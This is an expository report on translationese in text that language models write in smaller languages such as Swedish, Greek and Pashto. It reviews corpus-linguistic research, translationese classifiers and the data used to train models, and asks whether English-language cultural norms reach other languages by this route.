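# Translationese in Language Model Output and the Import of English-Language Cultural Assumptions

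## What translationese is and how it might carry culture

Translationese is the set of measurable features by which translated text differs from text originally written in the same language. The term goes back to the linguist Martin Gellerstam's *Translationese in Swedish novels translated from English* (1986). The classic example involves the common English pairing of an adjective with an all-purpose noun, as in "a silly thing happened". A translator who stays close to the English writes *en fånig sak hände*, while someone composing in Swedish would more likely write *något fånigt hände* ("something silly happened"). The construction with a noun is more frequent in Swedish translations from English than in original Swedish, according to Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann's *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026).

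The sentence *en fånig sak hände* is grammatical, and a Swede might write it without any influence from English, so a single instance proves little. Detecting the influence of English requires counting such sentences across many pages and comparing the total with that in native text, meaning text originally written in the language by native speakers.

Language models trained mostly on English also write in languages such as Swedish, Icelandic and Swahili. Their text in these languages may sound translated, and it may also take for granted the idioms, manners and moral views of English-speaking societies. People who complain that a chatbot "sounds American" often mean both, but a text can have either fault without the other.

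### Interference and general translation effects

*Translationese and Its Dialects* (Koppel and Ordan, 2011) describes two explanations that translation scholars have given for translationese. One, which the paper associates with Gideon Toury, is interference, in which the source language (the language a text is translated from) leaves its own marks in the target language (the language it is translated into). The *sak* sentence is a case of interference from English. Because each source language leaves different marks, Koppel and Ordan speak of "dialects" of translationese. Swedish translated from English would be one dialect, and Swedish translated from Finnish another.

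The other explanation, which they associate with Mona Baker, is the act of translating itself. General translation effects are features said to appear whatever the source language: simpler vocabulary and syntax, a more conventional style, and more explicit connections between statements. A translator may write "the man" where the original had only "he", or add a "therefore" that the author left to the reader. A text full of such additions looks translated, but a reader can't tell from them what the source language was.

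Skilled professionals produce translationese too, and Kunz and colleagues note that it is not generally a sign of poor translation. The text can be grammatically correct but lacks idiomatic phrasing, the phrasing a native speaker would choose. For example, the Swedish word *gåva* means "gift" but sounds stiff in a casual setting, where *present* is the better choice.

The idea has to be stretched somewhat to apply to language models, because when a chatbot answers a Swedish question in Swedish, there is no source text. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, ask whether models write other languages as native speakers do or whether their output reflects translation from a dominant internal language such as English. Researchers can check the text for features typical of translations, but finding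 them would show only that the output resembles translated text and would not settle what happens inside the model.

### How developers make a language model

Developers train a language model in stages, each with a different kind of text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, they feed the model passages, mostly from the web, and adjust it whenever it predicts the next word or word fragment badly. Recent models train on trillions of these fragments, learning grammar, facts, and which phrasings are common.

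Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages in which about 40% of documents are in English. Takase and Honda (2026) argue in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* that developers increase the share of English further in the training mixture. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, was trained on a corpus that was about 90% English and, according to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), 0.16% French.

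Few developers publish the language shares of their training data, so Takase and Honda estimated them. They had each model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counted the languages. The models they examined were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and their estimated English share was far above Common Crawl's. The method works only if a model's unprompted output mirrors its training data. For two versions of Llama 2, whose real language shares are public, the estimated ranking of languages correlated with the reported one at 0.77 and 0.80.

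The remaining text is unevenly spread. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and about twenty of these account for roughly 90% of Common Crawl's text, according to *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026). *BYOL* sorts languages into tiers by their word count in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of non-English web text drawn from Common Crawl (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025). A language with up to 5 million words is "extreme-low-resource", one with up to 2 billion is "low", one with up to 100 billion is "mid", and anything larger is "high". The table applies these boundaries to the word counts listed in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026).

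| Language | Words in FineWeb2 | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 35.7 billion | mid |
| Icelandic | 1.7 billion | low |
| Swahili | 570 million | low |
| Faroese | 101 million | low |
| Northern Sámi | 25 million | low |

The corresponding English collection is several hundred times the size of the Swedish one. A "smaller language" is therefore one with little digital text compared with English, regardless of how many people speak it. FineWeb2 contains three times as many words of Icelandic as of Swahili, even though Icelandic has a few hundred thousand speakers and Swahili has tens of millions.

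Not all of this text is native, either. Kunz notes that a high share of web text is machine-translated, especially in low-resource languages. Penedo and colleagues divided FineWeb2 into 1,868 language-script pairs, and in 1,320 of them (about 70%), more than half the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia.

A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning corrects this by training it on example requests paired with good answers. English has many such examples, but for Luxembourgish and languages in a similar position, researchers have often resorted to machine translation, according to *LuxInstruct* (2025). Norwegian Bokmål has about 5 million speakers and several models pretrained for it, yet Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, found no manually written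 instruction dataset to use, and they report that the usual substitute is translation from English. For Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and for Māori, Zamir and colleagues translated requests and answers from larger languages. A model trained on such a dataset learns to respond in Chichewa from examples of how an assistant behaves in another language.

In preference training, the developer rewards the answer judged better of two or more. The French government's public service compar:IA shows how people supply these judgements. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one answer before learning which models wrote them. Developers often use such votes to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer *A* a score *r(A)*. A standard formula links scores to votes:

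P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r(A)* − *r(B)*))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and the chance for *A* rises as its lead in score grows. The developer then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores. The formula does not include the reasons for a vote, so if the judges reward a cheerful tone or a particular view of family duty, the score reflects that as well as accuracy.

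Termignon and colleagues write that preference data in languages other than English is scarce and mostly not public. French makes up 1.5% of LMSYS Chat-1M, a large open collection of chatbot conversations. By February 2026, compar:IA had gathered more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its material was in French. But French is a major language, and a state pays for the work. Danish, next in line for the service, had contributed 1,240 requests. Samuel and colleagues assumed that no preference dataset was available for Norwegian.

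### What a text can assume about its reader

A cultural assumption is something a text takes for granted about its reader's society. This report is concerned with Anglophone norms, which are conventions or values that are usual in English-speaking societies but cannot be presumed in the target culture. The last condition limits what researchers can detect, because when Swedes and Americans share a view, its presence in a model's Swedish is no evidence of where the model got it.

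Idioms and references are the easiest carriers to spot. Kunz and colleagues report that a translation program turned "this dope watch", slang for a stylish watch, into *den här knarkklockan*, "this drug watch". The result is a calque, a word-for-word translation of a foreign expression, and it makes sense only to a reader who recognizes the English behind it. References work similarly when an answer mentions a school grade or a public holiday that exists only abroad.

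Conversational conventions govern how people greet, advise, refuse or address one another. English speakers often phrase advice as a question, such as "Why don't you go get some sleep?" OpenAI's GPT-5 rendered this in Swedish as *Varför går du inte och sover lite?*, keeping the question form. Annotators working with Kunz and colleagues tagged it as a subtle shift in meaning. The individual words are correct, but readers can take the Swedish sentence as a request for a reason.

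A text's moral framing is its moral vocabulary, the considerations it presents as relevant, and its default verdict. Suppose a woman asks whether to take a job abroad while her parents are aging. One answer discusses her goals and her right to set boundaries, and treats her parents' wishes as pressure to manage. Another starts with what she owes her parents and discusses how she could meet that duty from a distance. A model could write either answer in flawless Swahili, so a check for translationese would not distinguish between them.

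### The argument in four premises

The claim that language models import English-language culture into smaller languages by way of translationese combines several claims that need separate evidence:

1. Text that models write in smaller languages shows marks of translation.
2. Those marks come from English.
3. Text bearing those marks also carries Anglophone norms, and does so because of the route through English.
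4. Readers, or the languages themselves, take those norms up.

The "route through English" covers translated training data as well as any process inside the model that resembles translation.

A text can look translated without English being responsible. Simple vocabulary and plentiful connectives are general effects of translation from any language. The Bible was written in Hebrew, Aramaic and Greek, so a model that learned a smaller language largely from scripture could reproduce the marks of translation without any influence from English, unless the translators had worked from an English version. The marks may also come from the model's own stylistic habits rather than from translation. If a model overuses "furthermore" in English as well, translation from English cannot explain the habit. Valentini and colleagues include English in their comparison for this reason.

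Swedish text may show clear English influence without conveying any cultural values. *En fånig sak hände* takes its form from English but expresses no view of how to live. The same is true of a Swedish article on photosynthesis translated from English, however awkward its phrasing. English texts also convey ideas translated from other languages, so a Swedish version of an English book on Confucian ethics could combine English syntax with Chinese moral ideas.

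The word "because" makes the third premise a causal claim, so finding English phrasing and Anglophone norms in the same answers would not be enough to establish it. Both could stem from a common cause, such as a training corpus that is mostly English, without either producing the other. A model might pick up its moral outlook from American advice columns during pretraining, or from English-speaking judges during preference training, and then express that outlook in idiomatic Icelandic. If translation carries the norms, replacing translated training examples with native ones should weaken them. If the norms arrive separately, replacing the examples would improve the prose but leave the advice unchanged, and readers would have fewer cues that the advice came from elsewhere.

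People can also be exposed to a norm without adopting it. A reader in Nairobi can use a chatbot's recipe or tax advice and ignore its ideas about parents, much as people watch foreign films without changing how they treat their relatives. When attitudes do move towards those common in English-speaking countries, films, schooling and migration could explain the change instead, and they were influencing attitudes before chatbots existed.

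Speakers can adopt foreign phrasing without adopting foreign values. If enough Swedes begin to write *en fånig sak hände*, the construction becomes ordinary Swedish and stops being a sign of translation. Researchers who compare model output with recent native text would then find a smaller gap, even if the models had not changed. A study of how speakers adopt such phrasing therefore needs native text from before the models came into wide use.

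## What corpus studies found in translated text

Linguists began counting the marks of translation decades before language models existed. They usually use a comparable corpus, which combines translated texts with native texts of the same language, genre and period. Gellerstam's finding that *sak* phrases were more common in translated novels than in native ones is an early example.

Later studies of Swedish found less conspicuous signs of translation. Nilsson (2004), in *Translation-specific lexicogrammar*, found that the word *av* ("of" or "by") is more common in fiction translated from English than in fiction written in Swedish. Kunz and colleagues cite a 2022 book by Katourgi on translation-influenced Swedish, which documents participles modelled on English *-ing* forms. One example is *tittandes in i kameran* for "looking into the camera", where *när du tittar mot kameran* ("when you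 look at the camera") is more idiomatic. Katourgi also lists *Jag är en översättare* ("I am a translator"), which includes an article that Swedish leaves out before an occupation.

### Baker's universals and Toury's laws

Mona Baker set out the general translation effects in the chapter *Corpus linguistics and translation studies* (1993), and scholars came to call them translation universals. Three have received most of the attention, and researchers test for each in its own way:

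- For simplification, they look for fewer distinct words and shorter sentences.
- For explicitation (spelling out what the original left implicit), they look for added connectives, and for nouns where the original had pronouns.
- For normalization (the pull towards a conventional style), they look for an excess of the target language's typical patterns, such as a stock phrase where the original had an odd metaphor.

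The idea of explicitation predates Baker's chapter. According to *Translation universals*, Gideon Toury called explicitation an "almost general tendency" in 1980, independent of the translator, language, genre and period. Shoshana Blum-Kulka then studied how the links between sentences change in translation and framed explicitation as a hypothesis.

Toury's *Descriptive Translation Studies and Beyond* (1995) proposes two laws. Under the law of growing standardization, translators replace the original's unusual choices with common options in the target language. Under the law of interference, the source language can produce forms that break the target language's rules, such as the article in *Jag är en översättare*, or make normal forms more frequent, as with *en fånig sak hände*. Toury expected a culture to tolerate more interference when the source language has high prestige.

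Standardization moves a text towards the target language and interference moves it towards the source, but both can occur in the same passage. A translator may replace a striking metaphor with a Swedish cliché and keep the English sentence structure around it.

### The case against universals

*How do English translations differ from non-translated English writings?* attributes to Becher (2010) the criticism that researchers have defined explicitation in too many ways for their results to be compared. The evidence also conflicts. The same paper cites Laviosa (1998), who found support for simplification in the vocabulary of translated English, and Mauranen (2004), who found more unconventional word combinations in translations, which is hard to reconcile with a simpler and safer style.

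An apparent universal may also be a by-product of two particular grammars. Nilsson, in *An assessment of the translation-specificity of over-represented multi-word patterns*, examined the Swedish sequence *och som* ("and who", "and which" or "and that"). It occurred 100 times in fiction translated from English and 61 times in comparable Swedish originals. In 82 of the 100 translated cases, it joined relative clauses, as in "the house that we grew up in and that my father lived in". Nilsson then looked up the English source sentence for each of those 82.

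| What the English sentence contained | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both a coordinator ("and") and a relative word ("that", "who") | 25 |
| A coordinator only | 18 |
| A relative word only | 19 |
| Neither | 20 |

In 57 cases, the Swedish text had at least one linking word that the English lacked. A simple count would treat all of these as explicitation, but Swedish uses participle clauses much less than English does. Where an English novel described the Plague as a maid "killing her victims", the translator wrote *och som dödade sina offer* ("and who killed her victims"), because a literal version would have been grammatically dubious. Other additions were optional. A café "he liked called My American Cousin" became one "that he liked and that was called" by that name, although Swedish allowed shorter wordings. Nilsson judged that most of the extra explicitness came from differences between the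 two languages, but did not count the cases of each kind.

Defenders of translation universals can make the weaker claim that these features are general tendencies. *Translation universals* describes the term as a rebranding of that older notion, and a tendency can have some counterexamples. But it should still appear in translations from languages that nobody consulted when listing the features. Researchers can check this with classifiers.

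### How a translationese classifier works

A translationese classifier is a program that learns from labelled samples to tell translated text from native text. Koppel and Ordan built theirs from speeches in the European Parliament, in four steps:

1. They collected just under 500,000 words of English translated from each of five languages (Finnish, French, German, Italian and Spanish), and as much original English as the five sets combined. They cut every set into equal chunks of roughly 2,000 words, ignoring where one speech ended and the next began.
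2. They counted how often each of 300 function words (grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "me") appeared in a chunk. Each chunk became a row of 300 numbers.
3. They gave the program labelled chunks, and it found a weight for each word. A positive weight means that the word points to translation, and a negative weight means that it points to native text.
4. They tested the program on chunks it had not seen. In tenfold cross-validation, the researcher divides the chunks into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set once.

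Equal chunks matter because word counts in short passages depend mostly on chance. In the parliamentary speeches, "therefore" made up 0.287% of translated text and 0.153% of original text, or about six occurrences versus three in a 2,000-word chunk, and a single paragraph would be too short to show that difference.

Two measures recur throughout this literature. The type-token ratio measures variety of vocabulary:

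TTR = number of different words / total number of words

The frequency of a function word *w* is:

f(*w*) = occurrences of *w* / total number of words

Take two invented passages of twenty words each:

- Passage A: "He lost the vote and went home early. I called him, and we agreed to try again in the spring."
- Passage B: "The minister lost the vote and therefore left the chamber. The minister and the party agreed to repeat the vote."

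| Measure | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Different words | 18 | 12 |
| Type-token ratio | 18/20 = 0.90 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| "the" | 2/20 = 10% | 6/20 = 30% |
| Personal pronouns | 4/20 = 20% | 0/20 = 0% |
| "therefore" | 0/20 = 0% | 1/20 = 5% |

Suppose that training had produced the following weights, also invented, with every frequency in percent:

score = −1.5 + 0.1 × "the" − 0.1 × pronouns + 0.2 × "therefore"

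Passage A scores −1.5 + 1 − 2 + 0 = −2.5, and passage B scores −1.5 + 3 − 0 + 1 = 2.5. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) converts each score into the probability that the passage is a translation, about 8% for A and 92% for B. Koppel and Ordan used logistic regression, a method of this kind, with 300 words instead of three features. Many other researchers use a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups of chunks.

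The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because writers repeat words, so comparisons are only meaningful between samples of the same length.

### Programs against readers

Baroni and Bernardini (2006), in *A new approach to the study of translationese*, trained a group of support vector machines to identify translations among Italian articles about geopolitics. Together, they labelled 86.7% of articles correctly. Of the articles they labelled as translations, 89.3% were translations, and they identified 83.3% of all the translations. Their cues included function words and word classes, especially personal pronouns and adverbs.

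Ten people, five of them professional translators, did the same task. The program scored well above their average, though the best readers may have come close to its score.

Readers may fail to recognize translations because they attend to different features than classifiers do. *Translationese – a myth or an empirical fact?* (Tirkkonen-Condit, 2002) found that people could not readily pick out translations, and that they judged by how many items specific to the target language a text contained. A reader can notice a distinctively Finnish expression but doesn't count how often "the" appears. The finding is a reason not to rely on a native speaker's impression alone to tell whether a text is translated. It also means that readers miss much of what a classifier detects.

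### Which features give translations away

Volansky, Ordan and Wintner (2015), in *On the features of translationese*, tested the proposed universals by building a separate classifier for each set of features. If simplification were the main difference between translated and original English, measures of simplicity should separate the two well. Valentini and colleagues chose their own indicators partly by the accuracy of these classifiers, which they report as follows.

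| Feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mean sentence length | 65% |
| Mean word length | 66% |
| Type-token ratio | 72% |
| Pronouns | 77% |
| Punctuation | 81% |
| Single word classes | 90% |
| Function words | 96% |
| Sequences of two word classes | 97% |
| Sequences of three word classes | 98% |
| Function words in context | 100% |

For the word-class features, a program tags each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and counts the tags or sequences of tags. In Swedish, *en fånig sak* would count as article, adjective, noun, and *något fånigt* as pronoun, adjective. Counting these sequences can therefore reveal Gellerstam's pattern without recording which adjective the translator used. "Function words in context" are three-word sequences with at least two function words, in which a word-class tag may replace the third word, as in "the [noun] of".

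The measures of simplicity did worst and the grammatical sequences did best. Valentini and colleagues class the sequences as signs of interference, so the results suggest that the source language's grammar leaves a clearer trace than simplification does. However, the comparison somewhat favors the sequences. The type-token ratio gives the program one number per chunk, while sequences of three word classes give it many, and therefore more chances to find a difference.

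### Identifying the source language

Koppel and Ordan also tested whether a program could identify the language a text was translated from. The program saw only translated chunks and chose among five source languages, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. They report 92.7% accuracy, but their own breakdown by language adds up to 872 correct out of 1,000, or 87.2%. Both figures are far above chance, but the lower one is safer to quote.

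The program tended to confuse related source languages, most often French and Italian. It recognized 192 of the 200 chunks translated from Finnish, which belongs to a different language family. Translations from French used "of" and "finally" more often than the other translations did, while those from German used "here" and "then" more often and "of" less often.

Koppel and Ordan tested for universals by training a classifier to separate original English from English translated from one language, then running it on English translated from another. The classifier would work on the second set of translations only to the extent that it had learned features common to all translation, rather than interference from the first language.

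| Languages in training and testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same source language | 95–98.3% |
| Two Romance languages | 84.5–91.5% |
| German and a Romance language | 68.5–83.3% |
| Finnish and German | 62.3% and 80.8% |
| Finnish and a Romance language | 56–61.5% |

A classifier trained on translations from Italian scored close to the 50% expected from guessing when tested on translations from Finnish. Some words were rarer than in original English in translations from one language but more common in translations from another. "Me" made up 0.15% of words in original English, 0.03% in translations from Finnish and 0.20% in translations from German.

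Koppel and Ordan report three further results that support universals. A classifier trained on all five languages together distinguished translations from originals with 96.7% accuracy. When they reduced the 300 words to the twenty most informative in a separate sample, accuracy rose above 80% even between Finnish and the other languages. They also added newspaper articles translated from Greek, Hebrew and Korean, and a classifier for all eight languages reached 90.5% accuracy.

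These results are less decisive than they look. In the first and third, the program was trained and tested on the same source languages, so it could have learned a separate set of interference marks for each language. In the second, the sample used to choose the twenty words included all five languages. The strictest test was to train the program on the parliamentary speeches and have it classify the newspaper articles, whose translations came from entirely different source languages. Accuracy was 64.8%, and 58.8% when the program trained on the articles and classified the speeches. The difference between speech and print probably lowered both figures, since "he" and "his" were the only pronouns that were clearly rarer in translations in both.

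Some general marks of translation did appear. "The" had a frequency of 15.32% in translated speeches against 13.73% in original ones, and 15.36% against 13.31% in the newspapers. Most connecting adverbs were also more frequent in translations in both collections, though "actually" was rarer in both. The tendencies that Baker described therefore seem to be real, at least for translation into English, but they are weak compared with interference, the influence of the source language. This gives some reason for optimism about tracing the oddities of a Swedish text to English.

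### The topic confound

A classifier can score well by detecting a text's subject instead of whether it was translated. If the translated texts in a collection discuss fisheries and the native ones discuss pensions, a classifier that counts all words will learn to label texts containing "cod" as translated.

In earlier work on the European Parliament, van Halteren (2008) identified source languages from all words, including content words. Koppel and Ordan report that van Halteren noted that many of the clearest differences reflected the speakers' choice of topic. They used only function words to avoid this effect. Borah and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about features based on meaning, which Valentini and colleagues cite as a reason to count surface features instead.

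In collections for smaller languages, it is harder to match the subjects of native and translated text. For Pashto, Valentini and colleagues had to use native text from Pashto Wikipedia and text translated from English Wikipedia articles, so the two halves covered different subjects. They kept all chunks from an article on the same side of the split between training and test data so that the classifier could not recognize an article it had already seen. Accuracy on the human-written Pashto test set was 87.5%, compared with more than 99% for German, Spanish, Greek and English, where both halves were parliamentary speeches.

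Using function words reduces the confound but does not remove it. Speakers from different countries may differ in how often they refer to themselves, and a faithful translator would preserve that difference. So the lower frequency of "me" in English translated from Finnish could partly reflect how Finnish speakers give speeches.

### What machine translation adds

Machine translation is the more relevant case for language models because machines produced much of the translated text in their training data. According to Kunz and colleagues, Vanmassenhove and colleagues (2021) found that translation systems reduce the variety of words and word forms. Systems built on the transformer, the type of neural network also used in today's language models, lost less of this variety than older systems. Word forms here are inflections, such as case and verb endings, so the loss could matter more in heavily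 inflected languages like Finnish or Icelandic than in English.

Kunz measured the loss of variety in web text that a language model had translated into English from 24 languages. In 100-megabyte samples, the type-token ratio was 4.77% for native English, while the ratios for the translations ranged from 1.98% (from Kinyarwanda) to 3.58% (from Javanese). All of these ratios are low because the samples are so large.

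Part of the gap may have other causes. The native and translated samples came from different web pages, and a small language's web text may cover few subjects. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the figure was only 2.88% for Swedish, which had billions of words to draw on. Kunz also split text into words at spaces, so every misspelling counted as a new word. A model that corrects misspellings while translating would therefore lower the ratio.

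Kunz and colleagues compared translations of the same 600 film subtitles into Swedish, which removes the difference in content.

| Translator | Words | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT, a specialized translation system | 3,860 | 33.03% |
| GPT-5 | 3,913 | 34.83% |
| Human | 3,971 | 35.00% |

The human version is the most varied even though it is also the longest, which should have lowered its ratio. But the main annotator chose the sentences because OPUS-MT translated them awkwardly, so the sample favours the other two. GPT-5 comes very close to the human translator on this measure, which is modest evidence that newer models have recovered much of the lost vocabulary. The measure doesn't show whether their grammar still follows the English.

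Machine translationese differs from human translationese in more than strength. According to Kunz and colleagues, Bizzoni and colleagues (2020) found that human translations had similar properties in speech and in writing, while machine translations showed fundamentally different patterns. Ahrenberg (2017) compared a human and a machine translation of one article, and the results suggest one difference. The machine translation stayed close to the English, while the human translator reordered words and split sentences. A classifier trained only on human translations may therefore miss some features of machine translations, and one trained on a single system's output may learn patterns specific to that system.

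Toral (2019) studied post-editing, in which a person revises a machine's draft. Valentini and colleagues cite the study as showing that the revised text still exhibits translationese. Editors look for errors, and most features of translationese are not errors, so a dataset described as "checked by native speakers" can still be full of translationese.

### What the features are

Some marks of translation result from careful work by skilled translators. One English novel in Nilsson's material described a girl with bangles round her neck, "and who was more lovely than forest flowers". The Swedish *som* can refer to a person or a thing, so without *och* ("and") the description would have applied to the bangles. The translator kept the *och*, adding another example of a pattern typical of translated Swedish.

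The classifiers rely mostly on grammatical features, such as how often a text uses "the", how many pronouns it has, and which word classes follow one another. Koppel and Ordan chose function words so that cultural and thematic differences would not affect the result. They mention that earlier researchers, who had counted other words too, found "ladies and gentlemen" unusually often in translated speeches. They set aside this phrase, a convention for addressing an audience, as irrelevant to their purpose.

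A classifier built in this way can show that a Swedish text resembles a translation, and sometimes which language it appears to be translated from, but it can't detect what advice the text contains.

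## Whether model text in smaller languages looks translated

A language model can write Greek or Pashto without any source text. If a classifier trained on human translations still labels the result as translated, that supports the first premise. Valentini and colleagues ran this test on two models in German, Spanish, Greek, Pashto and English. Greek rates 3 and Pashto 1 on a scale of digital resources from 0 to 5, so the study includes at least one smaller language.

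### Classifiers trained only on human text

Valentini and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each language. Native speakers wrote half of the training text, and the other half was human translations from English. For the English classifier, the translations were from ten other languages. The researchers left out machine translations so that the classifiers wouldn't learn patterns specific to any one system.

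They then had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B write comparable text. For German, Spanish and Greek, each model received the first sentence of a statement in the European Parliament and continued it in the same style for about 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments). For Pashto, it received the title of a Wikipedia article and wrote the first ten sentences. The classifiers sorted these texts along with several comparison sets:

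- original writing by native speakers
- translations of human-written English by people, Google Translate, Gemini and Llama
- Google translations of English text that Gemini or Llama had written

The Google translations help separate the effect of translation from the models' own style. Google Translate handled the politicians' and the models' English in the same way, so a difference in scores must come from the English texts.

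### Results for German, Spanish and English

The table shows how many passages the classifiers labelled as translated.

| Text | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, writing directly | 60.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama, writing directly | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| Gemini, translating human English | 100% | 99.6% |
| Llama, translating human English | 100% | 95.3% |

The models' direct writing fell between native text and translation, with average rates of 48.9% for German and 45.7% for Spanish. Ordinary error cannot explain these rates, because these two classifiers made about two mistakes per thousand passages on human-written text.

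The classifier also labelled some of the models' English as translated. English cannot be a translation from English, so this suggested a problem with either the models' style or the data. To find out which, Valentini and colleagues repeated the test for three languages on Europarl-UdS, a version of the parliamentary collection limited to speakers known to be native. The English classifier now found little or no translationese in the models' English, while the rate for German was still 18 to 26 percentage points higher than for English. The pattern for Spanish was similar.

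But the classifiers trained on the cleaner data were less sensitive. The German classifier recognized only 76.0% of Gemini's translations and 60.6% of Llama's, compared with 100% in the main experiment, so it probably also missed some translationese in the text the models wrote directly.

The German classifier gave the most weight to *auch* ("also"), which is more common in native German than in translations. Frequent use of *äußerst* ("extremely") indicated translation. Both models largely avoided overusing *äußerst*, but their use of *auch* shifted towards the level found in translations. Valentini and colleagues suggest that preference training removes the oddities people notice but leaves the frequencies of common words unchanged.

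A small test with human readers is consistent with this. One native speaker per language, each a co-author of the study, labelled 60 single sentences. The German reader flagged none of Gemini's sentences and 37.5% of Llama's, and the Spanish reader flagged 28.6% for each model. The 60 sentences covered all the conditions, so these percentages probably represent three of eight sentences and two of seven. The readers mostly cited unusual words or combinations, not the frequency of common words such as *auch*.

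### Why Greek and Pashto scored lower

Valentini and colleagues added Pashto to see whether a shortage of training text would make translationese worse. But the classifiers labelled less of the models' Greek and Pashto text as translated than of their German and Spanish text.

They offer three possible reasons. English–German and English–Spanish are common translation pairs, so models may have read more translated German and Spanish than translated Greek or Pashto. Greek and Pashto also have very flexible word order, so English word order breaks fewer of their rules. German and Spanish are also more similar to English, which may make English patterns harder for a model to suppress.

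The training-data explanation is doubtful for Pashto, because machine translation makes up a high share of web text in low-resource languages. A simpler explanation is that the Pashto classifier was weak. Besides being less accurate on human text, it recognized only 83.0% of Gemini's translations and 78.0% of Llama's. The researchers acknowledge that some of the Pashto Wikipedia articles used as native text may be translations, and a classifier trained on such articles learns to accept some translationese as native. The passages were only ten sentences long, and the test set had only 100 per condition. The Pashto result is therefore weak evidence either way about whether model text looks translated.

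The Greek classifier does not have these problems. It made almost no mistakes on human text and recognized all of Gemini's translations and 92.2% of Llama's. But it had only two labels, native Greek and translated Greek, so a text that resembles neither still received one of them.

The Spanish results show that the classifier's scores can mislead. It labelled 34.7% of the texts Llama wrote directly in Spanish as translated, but a smaller share of the Llama speeches that Google Translate had translated from English. Valentini and colleagues found that Llama's texts contained unusually few articles. *El* ("the") appeared less than half as often as in Gemini's or human text, and the classifier treated a high frequency of *el* as a sign of translation, so a quirk unrelated to translation made translated text look native. A similar quirk could have lowered the Greek scores, so they do not establish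 that the models write more natural Greek than German.

### Register, prompts and older models

The native passages from the European Parliament are transcribed speech, while the translations are written work. *Auch* is a common particle in German conversation, so a text with too little of it may be too bookish rather than too close to English. The same problem affects an Icelandic language test built mostly from parliamentary speeches, in which some items include notes that the speaker of the house rang a bell. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) criticizes the test because even proofread transcripts are spoken language.

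The English comparison only partly addresses this objection. The models' English was as bookish as their German, and on the cleaner data their English rarely looked translated. But in the main experiment, the English classifier was trained on translations from ten languages, while the German one was trained on translations from English. A bookish style could resemble German translated from English without resembling English translated from other languages.

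The opening sentences are another concern because they came from speeches originally given in English. Valentini and colleagues had native speakers of German and Spanish rewrite the instructions in their own words, so that translated instructions would not influence the output, but they do not report how the opening sentences were translated. If Google Translate produced them, each model was told to continue a sample of translationese in the same style. The openings also gave the models the topics of the translated speeches rather than those of the native ones. A single sentence is unlikely to determine word frequencies over 2,000 tokens, but using openings from native German and Spanish speeches would remove the doubt.

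Both models date from the winter of 2024–25, and newer ones may do better. The results support the first premise for these models' German and Spanish, though the exact percentages depend heavily on the data and on quirks such as Llama's missing articles.

### Measuring distance from native text

*Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* (Guo, Conia and colleagues, 2024) measured how much model text differs from native text, whereas a classifier has to choose between "native" and "translated". It measured vocabulary and sentence structure separately.

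Their lexical measure compares how often each word occurs. Suppose that Swedish consisted of two words, *present* and *gåva*, both meaning "gift". Native writers use *present* 90% of the time and *gåva* 10%, while a model uses each half the time. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the two sets of frequencies, here to 70% and 30%, and measures how far each set lies from that average:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*)

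KL(*P*, *M*) = sum over all words *w* of *P*(*w*) × log₂(*P*(*w*) / *M*(*w*))

*P* and *Q* are the human and model frequencies, and *M* is their average. The example gives 0.147, or 14.7%. Identical frequencies would give 0%, and two vocabularies with no words in common would give 100%.

The syntactic measure works in three steps:

1. A parser turns each sentence into a tree that connects every word to the word it depends on, and labels the words as nouns, verbs and so on.
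2. A program compares trees in pairs by counting matching parts. It starts with single labels, then takes in each word's neighbours in the tree, and then the neighbours' neighbours.
3. A formula compares the two groups of sentences:

divergence = similarity among human sentences + similarity among model sentences − 2 × similarity between human and model sentences

Each term is an average over all pairs. If the model's sentences are no different from the human ones, the three averages are equal and the divergence is zero.

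Guo and colleagues selected 3,722 popular Wikipedia entries that exist in English, Chinese and French, and had six open-weight models write a description for each entry in each language. They compared these descriptions with the Wikipedia text. As a baseline, they measured the divergence between separate samples of human text. All values below are percentages, and lower values are closer to native writing.

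| Writer | English words | Chinese words | French words | English syntax | Chinese syntax | French syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 23.1 | 25.9 | 24.3 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 30.4 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 22.2 | 23.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.3 | 37.1 | 31.2 | 13.7 | 20.7 | 12.1 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 23.3 | 39.0 | 28.7 | 13.6 | 17.3 | 12.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 25.1 | 34.8 | 31.3 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 14.7 |
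| Llama 3 8B | 29.0 | 36.9 | 32.2 | 17.7 | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8 | 33.3 | 31.5 | 16.8 | 10.3 | 11.3 |

In vocabulary, the best model almost matched the human baseline in English, while the best results were 4.5 points above the baseline in French and 7.4 points above it in Chinese. Chinese is more distant from English than French is, so its wider gap does not fit well with the idea that similarity to English causes the trouble in German and Spanish.

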